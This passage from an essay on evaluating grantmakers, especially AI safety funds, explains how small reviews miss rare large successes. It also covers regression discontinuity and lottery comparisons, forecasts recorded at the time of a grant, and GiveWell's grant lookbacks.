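| ACX entries in the 2025 survey | 73 | 48% |
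| Manifund's regrants | 331 | 4% |

The formula treats each grant as a separate draw. Counting Manifund's 201 projects instead of its grants raises the 4% to 13%.

Sempere looked at a small part of what the LTFF eventually funded, so the 79% is the chance that such a review would miss successes among the fund's other grants. The ACX survey covered every grant in two rounds, so the 48% is the chance that a programme with good judgement would have no very large success in those rounds.

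Missing these successes also distorts any estimate of what an average grant achieves. Imagine a fund where one grant in a hundred produces 1,000 units of good and each of the others produces one. The true average is about 11. A reviewer who samples 23 grants will get an average of 1 if the sample includes no big successes, and about 44 if it includes one. Any estimate from a sample of this size will therefore be either about eleven times too low or at least four times too high.

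A small review will probably include some ordinary successes, but chance still affects its hit rate. Eleven of the 23 grants Sempere rated did at least as well as expected. If those 23 were a random sample from a large number of similar grants, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from roughly 29% to 67% (using Wilson's interval, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula). A donor could hardly use such figures to choose between funds, because two funds with 23 rated grants each would need hit rates about 29 percentage points apart before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

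### Hits-based giving and what it should report

The small funders took the idea of hits-based giving from a much larger funder, Open Philanthropy. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the argument, gives the example that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

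Karnofsky expected the best opportunities to be risky because philanthropists, who don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders, can back ideas that are too strange or too slow for governments and companies. He also pointed to past successes that could each outweigh a great many failures, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

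These examples show that huge successes happen, but not how often. Historians write about McCormick because the pill worked, and nobody has a list of the equally bold donors whose projects failed. To break even, a funder needs each success to be worth 20 times the cost of a bet if one bet in 20 succeeds, and 1,000 times if one in 1,000 does. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find the rate and offered $1,500 to have it carried out. Coefficient Giving still gives no count on its page. It names several successes and several disappointments, and otherwise says that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as expected and a few will do most of the good.

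Karnofsky also thought a hits-based funder should relax some ordinary safeguards, such as requiring strong evidence, deferring to experts and justifying every grant fully in writing. He accepted that such a funder would sometimes look overconfident and underinformed, and would run a real risk of being both. That makes it more important to check the results, because donors have less information for judging a grant when the funder makes it. Coefficient Giving is now somewhat more cautious. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases.

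A hit rate is a bad way to evaluate this kind of funder. The two funds in this table are invented, and each has spent $4 million.

| | Steady fund | Long-shot fund |
|---|---|---|
| Grants of $40,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 70 worth $80,000 each | 9 worth $80,000 each, 1 worth $20 million |
| Hit rate | 70% | 10% |
| Total value | $5.6 million | $20.7 million |
| Total without the best grant | $5.5 million | $0.7 million |

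The long-shot fund did almost four times as much good as the other fund, with a hit rate one-seventh as high. But a reviewer who picked 23 of its grants at random would have a 77% chance of missing its one large success, and would probably advise donors not to give to it. A low hit rate doesn't show that a fund did well, either. A third fund with ten modest successes and no large one would also have a 10% hit rate, but would have produced only $0.8 million in value from $4 million in grants.

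Such a funder should instead report its best estimate of the total value of its grants, as a range, and how much of that value came from the few most valuable grants. Readers could then see how much value remained without the best grant or the best three. They can do this with Alexander's estimate for ACX Grants because he named the companies and gave their prices. AI safety research has no market price, so the funder would have to explain how it compared the value of different results.

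The reviewer should spend the most time on the few largest successes, because a mistake about one of them can change the verdict on the whole programme. For each, the reviewer should find out who else paid, what the grantee would probably have done without the grant, and how much credit this funder deserves. For each of the other grants, one line is enough to record whether the grantee did the work, stopped, or can't be traced, and whether the grant caused any harm. Serious harm may be as rare as great success, and a small sample is just as likely to miss it.

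Hit rates are still useful for grants whose successes are about equally valuable. If a fund pays 100 people to train for research jobs, the share who get such jobs is worth knowing, even if one person later turns out to be exceptional.

### Applicants just above and just below the line

Larger research funders can estimate what would have happened without their money by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If a funder ranks 100 applicants and can afford to fund 30, the 30th gets a grant and the 31st doesn't, although the judges could barely tell them apart. One such pair is weak evidence, but across hundreds of competitions the two groups should closely resemble each other. If the winners do better afterwards, the grant is probably the reason.

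It works only if the judges can't move a favourite above the funding line and the researcher measures outcomes the same way for winners and losers. It also provides little information about the top-ranked applicants, who may include the future large successes. This is a smaller drawback for a donor, since extra money usually goes to applicants near the line.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren applied this approach to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They used all applications for its standard research grants from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful applications. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

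Those figures imply that a researcher who just missed a grant still published about 14 papers. A reviewer who looked only at winners would find about 15 papers each and could report a cost of $113,000 per paper, but the cost was $1.7 million for each paper beyond what winners would have published without the grant.

The authors attribute this to researchers finding money elsewhere when they lose one grant. So the study measures the effect of winning this particular grant in a field with other funders, and it doesn't show that medical research needs no funding. That effect is close to what a donor to one fund among several wants to know.

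Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, got a very different result for the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms. According to Brown and Howell (2018), in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes*, the study used 5,021 ranked applications from 4,545 firms in 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013. Each competition had, on average, about 11 applicants and fewer than two awards. Officials ranked the firms partly on the advice of outside experts and sent the list to a separate office. The officials didn't know how many firms would get money, so they couldn't easily move a favoured firm above the cutoff for funding.

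A first-stage award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). Awards also led to more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The National Academies give Howell's 2017 estimate as at least 30%, while *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a report for the department, puts it at about 250%.

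Manifund also used later fundraising to value its grants to Timaeus, but Howell could subtract the rate at which losing applicants raised money. Of every 19 winners who raised venture capital, about 10 would have raised it without the award. A funder that credited itself with all 19 would have overstated its effect by roughly a factor of two.

The awards helped most when firms were young, had no patents and had not won before. This may be why Howell's result differs so much from that of Jacob and Lefgren, whose applicants could more easily find other funding. If the same is true in AI safety, a stipend for an unknown graduate probably changes more than a sixth grant to an established group. Howell also concluded that the money helped by paying for prototypes, and probably not by signalling to investors that a firm was good. Several ACX grantees have said the opposite about their own grants,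 perhaps because ACX, unlike most government departments, has a popular blog.

Winners of the Department of Energy's first award could apply for a second, of about $1 million, which had no measurable effect on venture capital. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell explains that almost 40% of the winners never applied for the second award, and that a disproportionate number of those who didn't apply already had venture capital. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to check on grantees when they reapplied, which would have missed many of the best results in the department's programme.

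### Following up the people a fund rejected

No AI safety funder seems to have published a follow-up of its rejected applicants. Training programmes have tracked their alumni more closely, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit on the EA Forum, found that none of the 17 programmes it examined had published a comparison group of any kind. The programmes that discussed what difference they had made relied on asking participants.

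One obstacle is the small number of applicants. Suppose a fund traces the 50 people it only just accepted and the 50 it only just rejected, and finds 60% of the first group and 45% of the second working in the field. The 95% interval for that 15-point gap runs from about minus 4 to plus 34 points, so the grants may have made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the fund would need about 170 people in each group. The LTFF made 263 grants in its busiest reported year, so it might have reached that number over several years if it had been willing to include applicants somewhat further from the cutoff.

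No fund of this size could do the same for very large successes. If a grant doubled someone's chance of such a success from 1% to 2%, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference. The LTFF made a little over 820 grants in its whole existence.

Other funders complicate the comparison too. A rejected applicant may get the same stipend from someone else a month later, and the two groups will then look alike even if stipends are very useful. The reviewer should therefore ask everyone where else they got money. But a donor shouldn't dismiss the result, because it could mean that the fund's own grant was easy to replace. (It wouldn't be wholly wasted in that case, since the other funder would have been free to pay for something else.)

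Privacy is the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. Applicants don't expect the funder to look them up three years later, and few would want to appear on a public list of rejections. When the Long-Term Future Fund described applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, it fictionalised them so that readers couldn't identify anyone. The Department of Energy also keeps its rankings and losing applicants secret, but Howell got access by becoming an unpaid employee and publishing only overall results. A small fund could make a similar arrangement with an outside researcher and ask for consent on its application form.

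Some funds would also have to change how they make decisions. A regrantor who backs a former colleague hasn't ranked that person against anyone, so there is no cutoff with applicants on either side to compare. Managers at the LTFF did score applications, but a very enthusiastic manager could get a grant approved despite others' doubts. A reviewer would need the scores managers gave before they discussed the application.

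A lottery would be simpler. A fund with 40 borderline applicants and money for 20 could choose 20 at random and later compare the two groups without adjusting for their scores. Howell notes that administrators of government programmes are usually reluctant to run experiments, and grantmakers who take pride in their judgement may feel the same. But grantmakers would lose little by using a lottery here, since these are the applicants they found hardest to tell apart.

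### Writing the forecast down first

Hindsight also makes it hard to rate past grants fairly. Reviewers who know that the Timaeus team went on to help found a $160 million organisation will find its 2023 proposal more promising than it looked at the time, and they will see warning signs throughout Lone Pine Games' application if they know it never released its game. Even honest reviewers do this, because they can't forget the result when judging what the fund should have expected.

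Funders can fix this by writing down what they expect when they make the grant, as a specific event with a date and a probability. For example, "This should help her career" is too vague for a later reviewer to check, so the funder could instead write "There is a 60% chance that she will have a full-time research job in AI safety by the end of 2028", and the reviewer could then see whether it happened.

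Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began recording such forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts* page. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked how they had turned out. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018.

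The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. The exception was events that staff had called at least 90% likely. Only slightly more than half of those happened, but there were just eight.

Staff were less good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Prieto measured overall accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, only a little better than always saying 50%. Prieto reports that a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, suggested this might be because telling likely events from unlikely ones takes research, and staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

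This check had some of the same weaknesses as the reviews of small grants. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and could score it generously. Of the 1,345 forecasts that had come due, 602 (45%) had no true or false answer. Many of these were on hold until the grant came up for renewal.

A small fund could still copy the practice with little effort. If the LTFF had made three forecasts for each of the 141 grants it paid out in the eleven months to March 2024, a reviewer would have had 423 predictions to score. Most would have been about milestones, such as finishing a paper, and a fund can accurately predict whether a paper will be finished without knowing whether anyone needs it.

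Forecasts could also test the central claim of hits-based giving. If a fund writes down what counts as an outstanding success and then gives each of 100 grants a 5% chance of becoming one, it should expect about five. If those chances are right and the grants are independent, the probability of getting none is 0.6%, so a fund with none should conclude that it was too optimistic. But if it gave each grant a 1% chance, the probability of getting none would be 37%, so it would learn very little from that result.

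GiveWell has begun to publish reviews of its past health grants, which it calls "lookbacks". GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, which recaps a webinar from June 2026, describes four of them:

- A $17 million grant for small cash payments to Nigerian parents who have their children vaccinated was about twice as cost-effective as GiveWell had estimated.
- A grant of around $65 million paid for chlorine dispensers for drinking water. About a third as many people used them as GiveWell had expected, and it decided not to renew the grant.
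- A grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did about as well as expected.
- Three grants worth $13 million paid for advice to Tanzania's government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this, so GiveWell is less sure what the advice added.

GiveWell chose which grants to look back on, so these four don't show how often its grants succeed. Its grants are also large enough to justify surveys that would cost more than a typical AI safety stipend. But the chlorine result shows that a fund can be misled if it relies on its grantees' progress reports. The charity's routine monitoring had shown far more people using the dispensers than a separate study in Kenya found. GiveWell learned how low use was elsewhere only after it and the charity commissioned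 independent surveys.

The Tanzanian grants most resemble AI policy work, where a government may have its own reasons for doing what a grantee asked. GiveWell couldn't observe what would have happened without the advisers, but it checked medicines they hadn't worked on and found that stocks of those had grown more slowly. Someone reviewing Alexander's grants to Good Ancestors could similarly check whether the Australian government moved as far on technology issues the group hadn't worked on.
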